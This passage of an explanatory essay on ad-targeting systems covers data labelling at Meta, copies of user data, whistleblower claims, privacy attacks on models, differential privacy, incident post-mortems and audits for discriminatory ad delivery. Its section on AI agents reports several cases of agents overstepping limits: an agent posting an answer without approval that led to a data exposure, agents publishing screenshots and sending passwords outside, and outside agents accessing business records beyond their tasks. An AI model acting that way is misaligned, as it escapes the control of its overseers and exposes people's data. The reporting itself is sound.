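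The protection still depends on people in two places. Somebody has to find all the original tables that contain the restricted data, with the help of a machine-learning tool that classifies data. If they miss one, nothing labels its copies. An engineer may also mark a flow as "reclassified", meaning that the restricted data doesn't pass through it. That is correct when, for example, a program reads a phone number only to check that the field isn't empty. If the engineer is wrong, the data leaves the zone without its label.

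Meta wrote that it took years to fit the technology into its varied systems, and that a single complex requirement might involve hundreds or thousands of engineers. The checks used too much computing power for Meta's busiest systems until engineers made them ten times more efficient. Part of the difficulty was deciding what a rule meant in practice. Two Meta engineers, Kirti and Marsala, wrote in *Approaches and Challenges to Purpose Limitation across Diverse Data Uses* that translating such restrictions into code "is not yet a well defined concept in the industry".

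It is hard to judge how much of Meta's data the system now covers. In 2024 some systems still relied on the old checks, and Meta didn't say what share had moved over. In January 2025 Meta (2025) listed focusing on lineage early as one of the project's lessons. That April Meta (2025) reported that it had catalogued millions of data assets, such as tables, and was classifying them daily. By July, according to Meta (2025), Policy Zones had become "widely used" in the systems that process data in bulk. InfoQ (2026) reported that engineers had extended the infrastructure to generative AI, including data from Meta's AI glasses.

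All of these claims come from Meta. A catalogue of millions of assets is a great improvement on a list that took more than a year to reach 150 systems, but it doesn't show how many of the assets have the right labels. An outside auditor could test that by creating an account, giving it a made-up phone number for security only, and asking Meta a month later to name every table that contained the number. The auditor could then search the warehouse for the number to see whether Meta had missed any.

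Labels are harder to apply to the ads model. Suppose one of the thousands of columns in a training table holds restricted data. If its label passes to every model trained on that table and every score those models produce, much of the ads system will soon carry the label, which will no longer distinguish one use from another. If an engineer instead reclassifies the flow so that the label stops at the model, the weights may still reflect the restricted data. Searching for the made-up phone number wouldn't reveal this. This is partly why regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete whole models.

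## Security disclosures and attack studies: who can reach the data

Facebook's engineers had trouble finding every copy of a person's data, but anyone with the right permissions could open one copy without knowing about the rest. The data's exposure depends on how many copies exist, how long each one is kept and how many people can read it. All three tend to increase when engineers add parts to a system one at a time and seldom remove any.

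### One visit to a clinic's website

Suppose a woman reads a page about IVF on a fertility clinic's website. The clinic advertises on a social network and has put the network's pixel on its site. The pixel is a small piece of code that reports visits to the network, so the clinic can see which ads brought people in. The report contains the page's address, the time, and an ID that the network can match to her account.

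When a woman visits a health site, the network stores a report of the visit in a raw log. One program copies the report into a table sorted by account, and another uses that table to compute a feature, "visits to health sites in the past 30 days". Each time the network shows her an ad, it logs the feature's value and whether she clicked. If she sees 50 ads a day, her visit affects 1,500 logged rows before it drops out of the count, and all those rows go into the training table.

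A month later, an engineer wonders whether the type of clinic predicts clicks better than the total number of visits. To test this, the engineer copies three months of the account table into a new table, replacing the account IDs with random codes. The idea doesn't work, and the engineer moves to another team without deleting the new table.

| Copy | What it contains | Who can read it | When it disappears |
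|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Page address, time, ID | Pipeline engineers | After 90 days |
| Account table | The same, sorted by account | Several product teams | When she deletes her history |
| Training table | 1,500 rows that count her visit | All engineers who work on the ads model | After a year |
| Failed experiment | Page address, time, random code | The engineer's old team | Nobody set a date |
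| Model weights | A trace of what those rows taught the model | Engineers who can load the model | Later versions may inherit it |

If the woman deletes her history, a search for her account ID will find nothing in the experiment table. But the random code still links her visits, and one of those page addresses might be for a booking confirmation and contain her name.

Nobody in this example attacked anything or meant harm. The engineer had access because it is hard to predict which data will improve a model. Meta gave a similar reason for keeping features that no production model was using.

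Legal 500's *TERMS AND CONDITIONS APPLY* (2026) describes a lawsuit by users of Wisp, a website that sells prescription medicines. They alleged that Meta's pixel had collected details of the medicines they bought, and that Meta had linked these details to their Facebook accounts. A federal court dismissed the case on 13 November 2026 because the users conceded they had agreed to Meta's policies, which disclosed that Meta collected purchase information. Because the court ruled on consent, it didn't decide how many copies of the data Meta made or who could read them.

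### Two whistleblowers

Peiter Zatko, a former head of security at Twitter, complained to US authorities in 2022 that about half of the company's staff, several thousand people, had access to its live systems and user data. He later told a Senate committee that Twitter didn't know what data it had, where it was or where it had come from. Twitter called his account inaccurate and said it had fired him for poor performance. Elon Musk cited the allegations when he tried to get out of buying the company, but he completed the purchase before the trial, so the court never ruled on whether they were true.

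Attaullah Baig made similar claims about WhatsApp in a lawsuit filed in September 2025 against Meta, its owner. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*, he alleged that 1,500 engineers had "unrestricted access to user data". Any of them could have found an elected official's location from their IP address, and the phone number of the person they were messaging, according to an example from the suit in Tech Policy Press' *Breaking down the WhatsApp whistleblower lawsuit*. Baig also alleged that WhatsApp had no inventory of its user data or of the systems that stored it, and didn't monitor who accessed the data. He claimed that WhatsApp's head of global public policy had asked in a meeting whether they would end up "in the same situation as Mudge at Twitter", using Zatko's nickname.

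Meta told SecurityWeek that Baig had been a software engineering manager, not WhatsApp's head of security as he claimed. It also disputed his reason for suing, pointing out that a Labor Department agency had dismissed his first complaint after finding no retaliation (Brussels Signal, 2025).

A judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026 after finding that Baig hadn't adequately alleged that he had reported violations of securities rules, but she allowed him to try again (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit*, 2026). In September a judge let part of a revised version proceed (Berg, *Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit*, 2026). Meta then asked the court to dismiss the fourth version permanently, arguing that Baig still hadn't shown that the managers responsible knew about his reports (Eslinger, *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's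 Suit Axed For Good*, 2026). On 27 November the judge ruled that Meta and three executives must face the retaliation claim (Eslinger, *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*, 2026).

At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the ruling doesn't show that 1,500 engineers could read user data. Even a trial might not settle the number, because the main question would be whether Meta punished Baig for his reports.

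Zatko's complaint covered a whole company and Baig's covered a messaging service, so neither was specifically about an ads model. But Baig's claim about the missing inventory resembles what Zarashaw and Elia said about Facebook's systems. Zarashaw and Elia were answering questions on Meta's behalf, while Baig is suing the company, so the three are unlikely to have shared a motive for making the records look worse than they were. Zarashaw and Elia's testimony does not corroborate the figure of 1,500 engineers.

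### AI agents with access to company data

In March 2026 an AI agent contributed to a data exposure inside Meta, which the company confirmed. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted an answer without the engineer's approval, according to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, which drew on internal messages and an incident report.

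The answer was wrong, and an employee followed it. As a result, unauthorised engineers could see large amounts of company and user data for about two hours, according to NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

Meta's spokesperson said that "no user data was mishandled", that the agent had only answered a question, and that the engineer who acted on the answer could have avoided the problem by doing other checks. A human colleague could have posted the same bad advice, but this defence doesn't address permissions. One employee was able to make a large amount of data accessible by mistake, and whatever checks existed didn't prevent it. Public accounts don't identify the data, so it isn't clear whether any of it came from the ads system.

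The other reports of internal agents leaking data are weaker, because they come from security companies that sell protection against such leaks. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* describes a report by one of them, Glow. Programmers often attach screenshots to a proposed change to show colleagues what it does. On the code-hosting site GitHub, agents had no direct way to do this for private projects, so they put the screenshots in public projects and linked to them. In 93% of cases the screenshots were under a developer's own username, where an employer would be less likely to look.

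TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* reports a case from another vendor, NordLayer, involving an unnamed company. A coding assistant needed one access token from a settings file, but it read the whole file, including passwords for live systems, and sent the contents to an outside AI service. It did this in ten sessions over three weeks.

In both vendors' accounts, the agent was doing its assigned task and had permission to read what it leaked. An employee with the same broad permissions might have hesitated to publish a client's financial data. Ads engineers now use agents too, and an agent that can read every table its user can may copy a forgotten experiment somewhere far more people will see it.

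In October 2026 India's computer emergency team said that outside AI agents had gone beyond their assigned research tasks and accessed Indian organisations' business records, including personal data. The agents had used login details left in settings files and public code, and overly broad cloud permissions. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* reported that none of the organisations had noticed the intrusions, which the AI developers found in their own reviews.

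### What a trained model can reveal

A person who can't open any of the tables may still learn something from the model. Suppose one value of a feature, such as the address of a rarely visited page, occurs in only one row of the training log, and that row belongs to the woman in the clinic example. In a simple model such as logistic regression, the weight for that value starts at zero, and only her row changes it. Training pushes the weight above zero if she clicked the ad and below zero if she didn't, so anyone who can read the weight can tell whether she clicked.

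Larger models combine their inputs, so the trace is harder to read, but the risk remains. In *Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD*, Denison, Ghazi and colleagues (2022) warned that the weights of an unprotected ads model could reveal people's browsing history. They did this research at Google, which has a strong interest in its models being safe to use.

Researchers have mostly studied membership inference, the narrower question of whether someone can tell if a particular person's data was in the training set. Such inference can work partly because models often fit the cases they trained on slightly better than new ones. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) describes early work in which an attacker needed only a model's predictions, not its weights or training data.

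According to the survey, recommendation systems are also vulnerable, but they can be harder to attack because an outsider may see only a ranked list of items without scores. The attacker must then rely on indirect signs, such as how closely the recommendations match the person's earlier choices. This may require estimating the items' embeddings from other data, and errors in those estimates make the attacker's conclusions less reliable.

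An outsider studying an ads model sees the winning ads but not the scores behind them. An engineer who can load the model has much better evidence. What a person's presence in the training data reveals depends partly on who else is in it. If a social network trains its model on all its users, knowing that a woman was in the data shows only that she used the network, but if a clinic trains a model on its own visitors, it shows that she visited the clinic.

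### False clicks

Outsiders can also put information into an ads model, because it learns from how people, or programs posing as people, respond to ads. In the auction described earlier, ad B beat ad A with a bid of $1.00 a click and a predicted click rate of 2.5%. Suppose that prediction came from 25 clicks in 1,000 showings. If fake visitors load B another 316 times without clicking, its click rate falls to 1.9% (25 / 1,316), low enough to lose to A. B's advertiser pays only for clicks, so the fake visits don't appear on its bill.

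Fake clicks inflate an ad's click rate. For an ad with 10 real clicks in 1,000 showings, 15 fake clicks raise the rate from 1% to 2.5%. The model also learns from the features of the accounts that click, so it may start showing the ad to real people who resemble the fake accounts.

A real ads model uses far more evidence than one ad's click rate, and companies try to filter out fake traffic before it reaches the training table. But if fake traffic gets through, the error it causes can persist. An ad that loses its auctions is shown less often, so the model gets little new data to correct its estimate. If a company updates its model every hour from the last saved copy and discovers the fake traffic after ten days, it has built 240 versions on top of the error. To repair the weights, the company has to retrain from a copy saved before the fake traffic began, if it kept one.

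### Fewer readers and fewer copies

Limiting access is the most direct defence. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each engineer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of misusing data or having an account stolen. With 1,500 engineers, the chance of at least one incident a year is 14%. With 50, it is 0.5%. The number of people with access therefore matters even if nearly all of them are honest.

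Restricting access slows engineers down. The dataset for one of Meta's models received about 80 proposed features a day. If someone spent half an hour on each proposal checking whether the engineer needed the data, the reviews would take 40 hours a day, or five people's full-time work. Reviewers with that workload might start approving everything. A company can reduce the workload by letting engineers test ideas on made-up or heavily reduced data first and reviewing only the promising ones. However, a small improvement may not show up in such data.

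Expiry dates ensure that forgotten copies get deleted. If the network had given the account table a 90-day limit and made every copy inherit it, the failed experiment's copy would have been deleted without anyone having to remember it. But the engineers could no longer repeat old tests, and a model that learns from yearly patterns, such as Christmas shopping, needs data older than 90 days.

Deleting data on a schedule also makes past ads harder to explain, because an investigator would need the old weights and feature values. A company could keep them in a sealed archive that only a few investigators can open. The archive would still hold records such as a user's clinic visit, but perhaps five people could read them instead of hundreds.

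Systems like Meta's Policy Zones check the purpose for which data is being used at the moment of use. These checks take a lot of engineering work and are only as strict as the purpose the company has declared. In the Wisp case, the court held that users had consented to Meta receiving data about their purchases. If a company's policy allows it to use such data for ads, a purpose check will let the data reach the ads model.

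### Adding noise during training

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can depend on any one row of its data. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in a single row, and let S be any set of models that training might produce. The training method satisfies the definition if, for every such pair and every S:

Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

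A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. At ε = 0.5, adding or changing one row can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely, leaving aside δ, a tiny allowance for exceptions. Someone who thought a row had a 50% chance of being in the data could become at most 62% sure it was. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, and the same person could become up to 99.995% sure.

The usual way to do this is to change each training step. For each row, the program calculates how that row would adjust the weights, and shrinks the adjustment if it exceeds a fixed size. It then averages the adjustments for a batch of rows and adds random noise before updating the model. Suppose the woman's click would have raised her weight by 0.3, and not clicking would have lowered it by 0.3. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the weight ends up above zero 62% of the time if she clicked and 38% of the time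 if she didn't, so it is now only weak evidence of whether she clicked.

Noise also hides patterns the model is supposed to learn. Denison and colleagues measured this effect for three predictions: whether a person clicks, whether a click leads to a conversion such as a purchase, and how many conversions follow. They used a public dataset from the ad company Criteo for clicks and a private one for the other two. The table shows how much each model's error score rose compared with a model trained without noise.

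| ε | Clicks | Whether a conversion follows | Number of conversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 10% | 97% |
| 1 | 14% | 10% | 86% |
| 3 | 9% | 9% | 68% |
| 10 | 6% | 7% | 61% |
| 50 | 6% | 6% | 41% |

For the first two predictions, the error score is the chance that the model ranks a random negative case above a random positive one. At ε = 0.5, this chance rose from 19.4% to 22.5% for clicks. The score for the number of conversions has no natural zero, so a 97% rise doesn't mean the predictions were twice as bad.

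The loss of accuracy for clicks was large by the standards of an ads business, although Denison and colleagues called it small and it was much smaller than many engineers had expected. Even at ε = 50, where the privacy guarantee is very weak, the share of pairs the model ranked correctly fell by about 1.1 percentage points. Google's search ads engineers treated a 0.1% improvement in a similar score as significant. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it suggests that adding this much noise could cancel the gains from ten or more successful launches.

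Training also needed more computation. A simple version of the method ran at about an eighth of the normal speed with small batches and ran out of memory with larger ones. A more efficient version matched the normal speed for batches of 1,024 rows. At ε = 0.5, using larger batches and 64 passes over the data instead of 8 raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from about 75% to 77%, but a company that updates its model every hour might not have time for 64 passes.

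Later work has tried to reduce the loss by adding less noise. *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (2024) protects only some of the features, along with the record of whether the person clicked. For example, the method could protect visits to health sites but not the hour of day. It beat two simpler methods on real ads data. But someone has to decide which features are sensitive, which is difficult when there are thousands. Criteo has since released a larger public dataset, *CriteoPrivateAds* (2025), which lets outsiders test such methods. It is designed around the limits that browser makers have proposed for private advertising.

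Another approach keeps each person's data on their own phone. In *SecEmb* (2025), phones send encrypted model adjustments to a server that can read only the total. Each phone adds random noise to its adjustment for privacy. If 100 phones each had to hide their own adjustment, the total would contain ten times the noise needed to hide one person's. Because the server sees only the total, each phone can add a tenth as much. On a set of film ratings, the simplest model lost no more than 2% of its accuracy at ε of 2 or above. Models with more parameters lost more, which is a bad sign for ads companies moving to larger models. Film ratings are also much easier to work with than ads data, where clicks are rare.

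*Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (2025) tested four recommendation models on film and restaurant data. It found ranges of ε that balanced privacy, accuracy and bias acceptably, but the best setting depended on which of these mattered most. It left for future work a privacy guarantee that covers all of a person's interactions rather than just one.

That gap matters a great deal for advertising. Denison and colleagues' guarantee also covers one row at a time, and the clinic visit affected 1,500 rows. In the worst case the values of ε add up, so a guarantee of 0.5 per row becomes 750 for all 1,500, which is no meaningful limit. The model would probably reveal far less than that, but the mathematics no longer guarantees it.

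Running many experiments on the same data also weakens the privacy guarantee. Meta trained 82 large combined models for one release. If it had trained each with ε = 0.5 on the same rows, the guarantee against an engineer who could read all 82 could weaken to ε = 41, even for a single row. The noise limits only what the models reveal, and that engineer might also have permission to open the training table, where the woman's 1,500 rows have no noise.

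## Incident records: what breaks and how the cause is found

When an ads system breaks, engineers have to fix it, even if no one could have explained how it worked. Companies publish little about these failures, but the few accounts available show what tends to go wrong and how much of the system engineers need to understand to find the cause.

### Outages in one Google pipeline

Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, examined outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. They classified the outages by whether the cause had to do with machine learning, as when a training run settles on bad weights, and separately by whether it came from the pipeline being distributed, meaning that many computers share the work and must coordinate. For example, if two computers process the same batch of clicks, the click count comes out too high, which could also happen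 in a pipeline with no model.

Most of the outages were not mainly about machine learning and had more to do with the distributed pipeline. In *Demystifying ML in Production*, McGlohon (2021), a Google colleague, reported that 30% of the outages in the study were "inherent to ML" and 40% were "inherent to distributed systems". Between 30% and 60% were neither, depending on how many outages fell into both categories. McGlohon's examples of the usual causes were badly checked updates, overloaded servers and unexpected interactions between systems.

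The study's title gives the period as a decade, but its abstract mentions almost 15 years of running such pipelines, and McGlohon's slides refer to 15 years of post-mortems, the reports engineers write after an outage. Papasian and Underwood didn't name the product in their abstract. But Underwood had founded the reliability team for Google's ads models and Papasian had worked in the company's ads quality group, so it may well have been an ads pipeline.

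These percentages are based on the number of outages, so a stalled server that someone restarts in ten minutes counts as much as a bad model that loses money for a month. Engineers can also report only the outages they notice, and a dead server is much easier to notice than a model that has become 2% less accurate. The true share of machine-learning faults could therefore be higher than 30%.

A long-run average can also hide how unevenly failures arrive. *Forecasting Extreme Production Outages in Agile, Big Data and Machine Learning Services*, a 2025 Google paper, used three years of incident statistics from services with billions of users. It sorted outages by cause, including experiments, machine learning and migrations between systems. Outages from a single cause often came in more extreme bursts than outages as a whole.

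### Three faults and the time they took to find

In October 2021 Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed, according to an internal report described in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022). Facebook normally lowers the ranking of posts from accounts that fact-checkers have repeatedly flagged. Instead, the system was spreading these posts, and their views rose by as much as 30%. The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then came back several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

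The cause was a software bug that had been in the system since 2019 without any noticeable effect. Like an ads system, the News Feed uses models to rank what people see. The bug fits Google's finding that most causes of incidents lie outside the models.

The internal report said the fault had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". According to TechHQ, Meta's spokesperson said it had affected "only a very small number of views", because most posts were never eligible for a lower ranking. These statements could both be true if, for example, half of all views went through the faulty check but only one in a thousand of those posts should have been ranked lower. The bug would then have changed one view in 2,000.

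Unity, which makes software for building video games and sells ads inside them, had a more expensive failure. Its Audience Pinpointer tool estimates how valuable a player would be to an advertiser. In February and March 2022, growth in the division that sells ads slowed sharply. According to Unity's *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022), a fault in the company's platform had made the tool less accurate. Unity had also lost the value of some of its training data, partly because it had taken in bad data from a large customer.

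Unity expected the two problems to cost it about $110 million that year, including the cost of delaying new products while engineers made repairs. For comparison, its revenue in the first quarter was $320 million. Its chief executive said the company had "built more for growth and less for resiliency" and was now adding monitoring, alerts and recovery systems.

Unity didn't say when its engineers found the bad data. Revenue slowed in February, and by May the company said it understood the problems, which suggests a diagnosis within about three months. An investor alleged that managers hid known defects and customer complaints for at least a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Unity Software Leaders Accused of Insider Trading on Bad Metrics* (2023). A class action over the tool was dismissed in April 2025, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, and investors then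 dropped a related suit, so neither case established when Unity knew.

The most recent of the three faults was in the auction rather than the model. In 2025 Snap made, and later undid, a change meant to help advertisers. The change caused "some campaigns to clear the auction at substantially reduced prices", the company told investors that August. Its ad revenue growth fell from about 9% in the first quarter to 1% in April, then recovered during May, according to PPC Land's *Snap expands Sponsored Snaps amid platform challenges and growth metrics*.

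The timing suggests that Snap found the cause within weeks, although it didn't give the dates. Snap also attributed part of the slowdown to the timing of Ramadan, so the fault may not explain all of it. Snap's shares fell more than 17% the day after the announcement, and a shareholder sued, alleging that managers had concealed the problem (Bloomberg Law's *Snap Shareholder Sues Board After Ad Tool Glitch Dings Sales*, 2025).

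### Following one fault from release to repair

Engineers can find and undo a fault like Snap's without being able to explain the model. They need to know what the system's measurements normally look like and have a working earlier version to restore.

*Reliable Machine Learning* (2022), an O'Reilly textbook that Underwood co-wrote, describes the usual precautions. Some alarms cover the machinery, such as whether new data is arriving. Others cover basic facts about a model, such as whether a new version is the expected size and loads without errors. Engineers can set up both kinds without knowing anything about the model's contents. The quality of the model's predictions is the hardest thing to monitor, because there is no clear line between a broken model and one that could simply be better.

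Engineers can also test a new version before users see its results. In a "dark launch", the new version processes live requests and logs its answers, but the site doesn't use them. In a staged release, the new version handles a small share of the traffic first, then a larger share if nothing goes wrong.

Suppose a company earns $10 million a day from ads and changes its auction code to help small advertisers. In a fifth of auctions, the new code mistakenly skips the runner-up and sets the price from the third-placed ad. In the auction described earlier, ad B's advertiser should pay 80 cents a click because showing the runner-up is worth 2.0 cents. If showing the third-placed ad is worth only 1.5 cents, the new code charges 60 cents.

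No input alarm goes off, because the data is fine. The company releases the new code to a random 1% of its traffic and keeps another random 1% on the old code for comparison. For simplicity, suppose all other ads should also cost 80 cents a click and have a click rate of 1%.

| Measure | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that fail | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Click rate | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Average price per click | $0.80 | $0.76 |
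| Revenue per thousand showings | $8.00 | $7.60 |

An alarm goes off because revenue per showing is 5% lower with the new code than in the comparison group. Across the whole company the loss is only 0.05%, or $5,000 a day, which nobody would notice on a chart of daily revenue. If the company had released the code to everyone at once, the loss would have been $500,000 a day.

The engineers switch the test group back to the old code before they know what went wrong. Then they run the same requests through both versions without charging anyone and list the auctions where the prices differ. In each of those auctions, the new code used the third-placed ad. That leads them to the faulty lines without their needing to know why the model gave B a 2.5% chance of a click.

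Finally, they write a post-mortem that records when the fault began, what it cost, how they found it and why their earlier tests missed it. It also assigns follow-up work, such as adding an automatic test that the winner's price always depends on the runner-up. Engineers who join the team later can learn from it, and a large collection of post-mortems makes a study like Papasian and Underwood's possible.

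### Where the repair gets harder

In the example, the company caught the fault because it had set an alarm on revenue. If it had watched only what advertisers paid per click, the 5% drop would have looked like a success. Snap's change was meant to improve results for advertisers, and it may have passed tests because lower prices do improve them. Snap's earlier account described automatic checks on features and scores, but both can be normal while the auction charges too little.

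The search also takes longer once a fault has reached everyone. Suppose the company notices the missing revenue a month later, after launching 40 other changes. Engineers can turn off half the changes for a test group and see whether the revenue comes back, then repeat this on whichever half contains the fault. Six rounds are enough to find one bad change among 41. But this works only if a single change is responsible and engineers can turn the changes off separately. A search through recent launches could also have missed Facebook's bug, which had been in the system for about two years before it had any visible effect.

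Some effects of a faulty change remain after engineers restore the old code. Advertisers who paid too little for weeks may have changed their bids, and some may pull out when prices rise. Snap said in its letter, quoted in DesignRush's *Snap's Q2 Ad Growth Drops to 4%*, that growth had improved "as advertisers adjust their bid strategies" after it undid the change.

Bad training data can be even harder to undo. As with fake clicks, the company has to go back to a model it saved before the bad data arrived. That model hasn't been trained on newer ads, and any later model has to be trained on cleaned data. Unity expected to rebuild its data, then train and improve its models, and then win back its customers' spending. It expected about 60% of the loss to come in the second quarter, 30% in the third and 10% in the fourth.

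In *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, Murphy and Underwood (2025) describe two problems with staged releases of models. A model's behaviour depends on what users do, so engineers may have to watch it for a long time, which delays the release. Companies also often run several models at once, and these can affect one another so much that there is no stable version to compare against. The article is mostly about language models, but both problems apply to ads, where competing models draw on the same advertisers' budgets.

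### Whether engineers need to understand the model

McGlohon argues that none of this makes machine learning a special case. Reliability engineers often work on systems they don't know in depth, and they manage the risk with general techniques, such as checking every change before release and making failures obvious. She calls the supposedly magical part of machine learning "just another limited-observability system", meaning one that engineers can see into only partly. She also warns that engineers who treat models as unknowable tend to work around problems instead of solving them.

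The record supports much of this. Most of the outages in Google's pipeline had ordinary causes. Snap undid a change to fix its problem, and Facebook fixed a software bug. If companies had to fully understand these systems to run them safely, they could hardly run them at all, yet the pipeline that Papasian and Underwood studied had been running for at least a decade.

Modularity also works well most of the time, even though each engineer knows only one part. But the engineering blog post *The demon of the gaps* points out that it fails when problems cross the boundaries between parts.

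Underwood gave an example in a 2021 talk, *Nothing to Recommend It*, based on a real outage that he disguised as a failure at an online yarn shop. No automatic alarm has gone off, but customer support tells an engineer that people have been complaining about "weird" search results for several days. The finance department also reports that revenue is down.

The engineer talks to people in five parts of the company and finds nothing wrong with the model, which has trained on new data and is running without errors. The engineer and a colleague then compare 100,000 searches from that day with 100,000 from four weeks earlier. They find that customers have started looking for lighter yarn because the weather is warmer, and the best supplier of it is out of stock. The model makes odd suggestions because the shop has nothing suitable to sell, so going back to an earlier version of the model would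 not have helped.

To find the cause, the two engineers looked through customers' searches without proper safeguards. Underwood recommended that engineers have no access to user data by default, and that privacy experts review any exceptions. This protects users but can slow a diagnosis while the company is losing money.

He warned more broadly that model quality is so hard to monitor that "many incidents are detected first in public". He had also called the question of who should handle quality problems unsolved. It was still open four years later, when he and Murphy wrote that the people responding were mostly users and the staff who built the model. They cited a 2024 survey in which half of the machine-learning practitioners said they didn't monitor their models' performance in live use. The survey covered machine learning generally, and large ads companies probably monitor their models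 more closely because a bad one costs them money within hours.

McGlohon's argument is convincing for keeping a service running but weaker for judging whether it is doing what it should, because most of her techniques detect a change from normal. They can show that today's model is worse than yesterday's, but yesterday's model may have been harmful too.

### Faults that leave no record

People notice quickly when a service stops working, but harm that doesn't interrupt the service can last much longer. In an outage on 12 June 2026, users began reporting trouble with Facebook at about 9:21 a.m., and by 9:35 Meta had posted a notice about problems with its ad tools (PYMNTS's *Meta Reports Outages Across Facebook and Instagram*, 2026).

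Suppose an ads model has learned that certain people click on gambling ads late at night. Many of these people are trying to stop gambling. Every recent version of the model has learned the same thing, so the test and comparison groups show the same pattern. Click rates and revenue look healthy, so no alarm goes off and nobody writes a post-mortem.

A company that releases new code to 1% of its traffic for a day could also easily miss a 0.1% loss, because an A/B test may need more than a billion showings to detect a change that small.

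Behaviour that the platform's rules allow may also harm advertisers. In late 2025 some Meta advertisers complained that the system was spending their whole daily budget, and sometimes 150% of it, in the first hour of the day, often between 1 and 2 a.m. The ads reached people who seldom bought anything. AdExchanger's *Meta’s Ad Platform Is Going Haywire In Time For The Holidays (Again)* (2025) drew on anonymous interviews with ten advertisers and noted that Meta lets its system spend 150% to 200% of a daily budget in one day. An alarm that checked only whether ads were running and budgets were within their limits would not have gone off. Meta said it had fixed a few technical bugs and saw no further worrying trends, but six of the advertisers said the problems continued.

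Two of the advertisers also said Meta had turned on an AI feature for prices and promotions without their asking. Another advertiser wrote publicly that Meta's AI had advertised a 100% discount, using codes the business had created for free gifts. A year later, *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) described reports that Meta's tools were posting discount offers even for businesses that had turned promotions off. These reports don't show whether the complaints from the two years had the same cause.

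A system's owner may publish almost nothing about the cause of a failure, even an obvious one. Early on Sunday 23 April 2023, Meta's system began spending advertisers' money far too fast. One business that usually spent $2,000 to $3,000 on a Sunday had spent $60,000 by 9 a.m., according to AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta’s Overspending Glitch*. Days later, Meta's only official explanation was that a "technical issue" had caused "ad delivery issues for some advertisers", and it had not directly notified those affected (AdExchanger's *Meta Has Lost The Pulse Of Its Customer Base*).

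Unity and Snap explained their faults when they reported disappointing revenue to investors, and the public learned the details of Facebook's from a leaked report. A company with no shareholders to inform and no leaks could have had similar faults without outsiders knowing. Outsiders disagreed about whether the safeguards had worked during Meta's overspending fault. AdExchanger wrote that Meta's system had stopped applying cost caps, the limits advertisers set on what they will pay for a result. MediaPost's *Advertisers Advised To Pursue Meta For Refunds For Delivery, Overspend Glitch* said that companies with cost caps had escaped the problem. In a later statement about the refunds, Meta blamed a technical issue in its "automated systems" for the faster spending and more variable costs.

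## Experiments: testing the system from outside and from inside

An alarm compares an ads system with its own past, so it can't catch a harm that every version has caused. Finding such a harm takes an experiment designed to detect it. People outside the company can do this by buying ads and recording who sees them. Engineers inside can also change the model's parts and watch what happens.

### Two ads that differ in one respect

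Suppose a warehouse advertises jobs to adults of either sex, and 60% of the people who see the ad are men. The platform's model may have favoured men. But perhaps more men were online that day, or other advertisers were paying more to reach women.

Researchers get around this by buying two ads that differ in one respect, such as the picture, and running them at the same time with the same budget and eligible audience. Rival bids and the mix of people online affect both ads equally. If one ad reaches 60% men and the other 40%, the gap comes from ad delivery, the platform's choice of which eligible people see each ad.

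In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) used this design on Facebook, running hundreds of ads for just over $8,500. They set the same audience for a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad. The people who saw the bodybuilding ad were over 75% men on average, while those who saw the cosmetics ad were over 90% women.

Facebook told advertisers the sex and region of the people an ad reached, but not their race. The researchers therefore took names from North Carolina's voter records, which list race. They uploaded the names of white voters from one group of cities and Black voters from another, so a viewer's region indicated their race. They could then repeat a test with the two groups of cities swapped, in case the cities themselves affected the results. The researchers excluded the roughly 10% of viewers who were outside both groups of cities.

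Ali and colleagues used these methods to test ads for eleven kinds of job. Their ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white, while the audience for their janitor ads was over 65% female and over 75% Black. Audiences for their ads for houses and flats ranged from 51% to 72% Black, depending on the property. They cautioned that these results showed how Facebook delivered their own ads, and that other lumber ads might be delivered differently.

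In one test, they ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men for the cheapest campaigns and under 45% men for the most expensive. One explanation, from an earlier study by Lambrecht and Tucker, is that advertisers compete harder for women, so an ad with a small budget loses more of the auctions to reach them. An ad can therefore reach mostly men even if the model's predictions are perfect.

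### Tracing a cause without access

A paired test shows that the platform treated two ads differently, but it usually doesn't show which part of the system was responsible. Ali and colleagues got further than most by removing parts of the ad.

The experiment started with two ads that contained only a link, one to a bodybuilding site and the other to a fashion magazine. Their audiences were 48% and 40% men, respectively. Adding the text and headline changed these shares little, but adding the pictures changed them to 91% and 5%.

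To test whether Facebook had shown the bodybuilder picture to more men because men had clicked on it more, the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours. Within an hour the audiences had swapped too, although men and women were clicking about as often as before.

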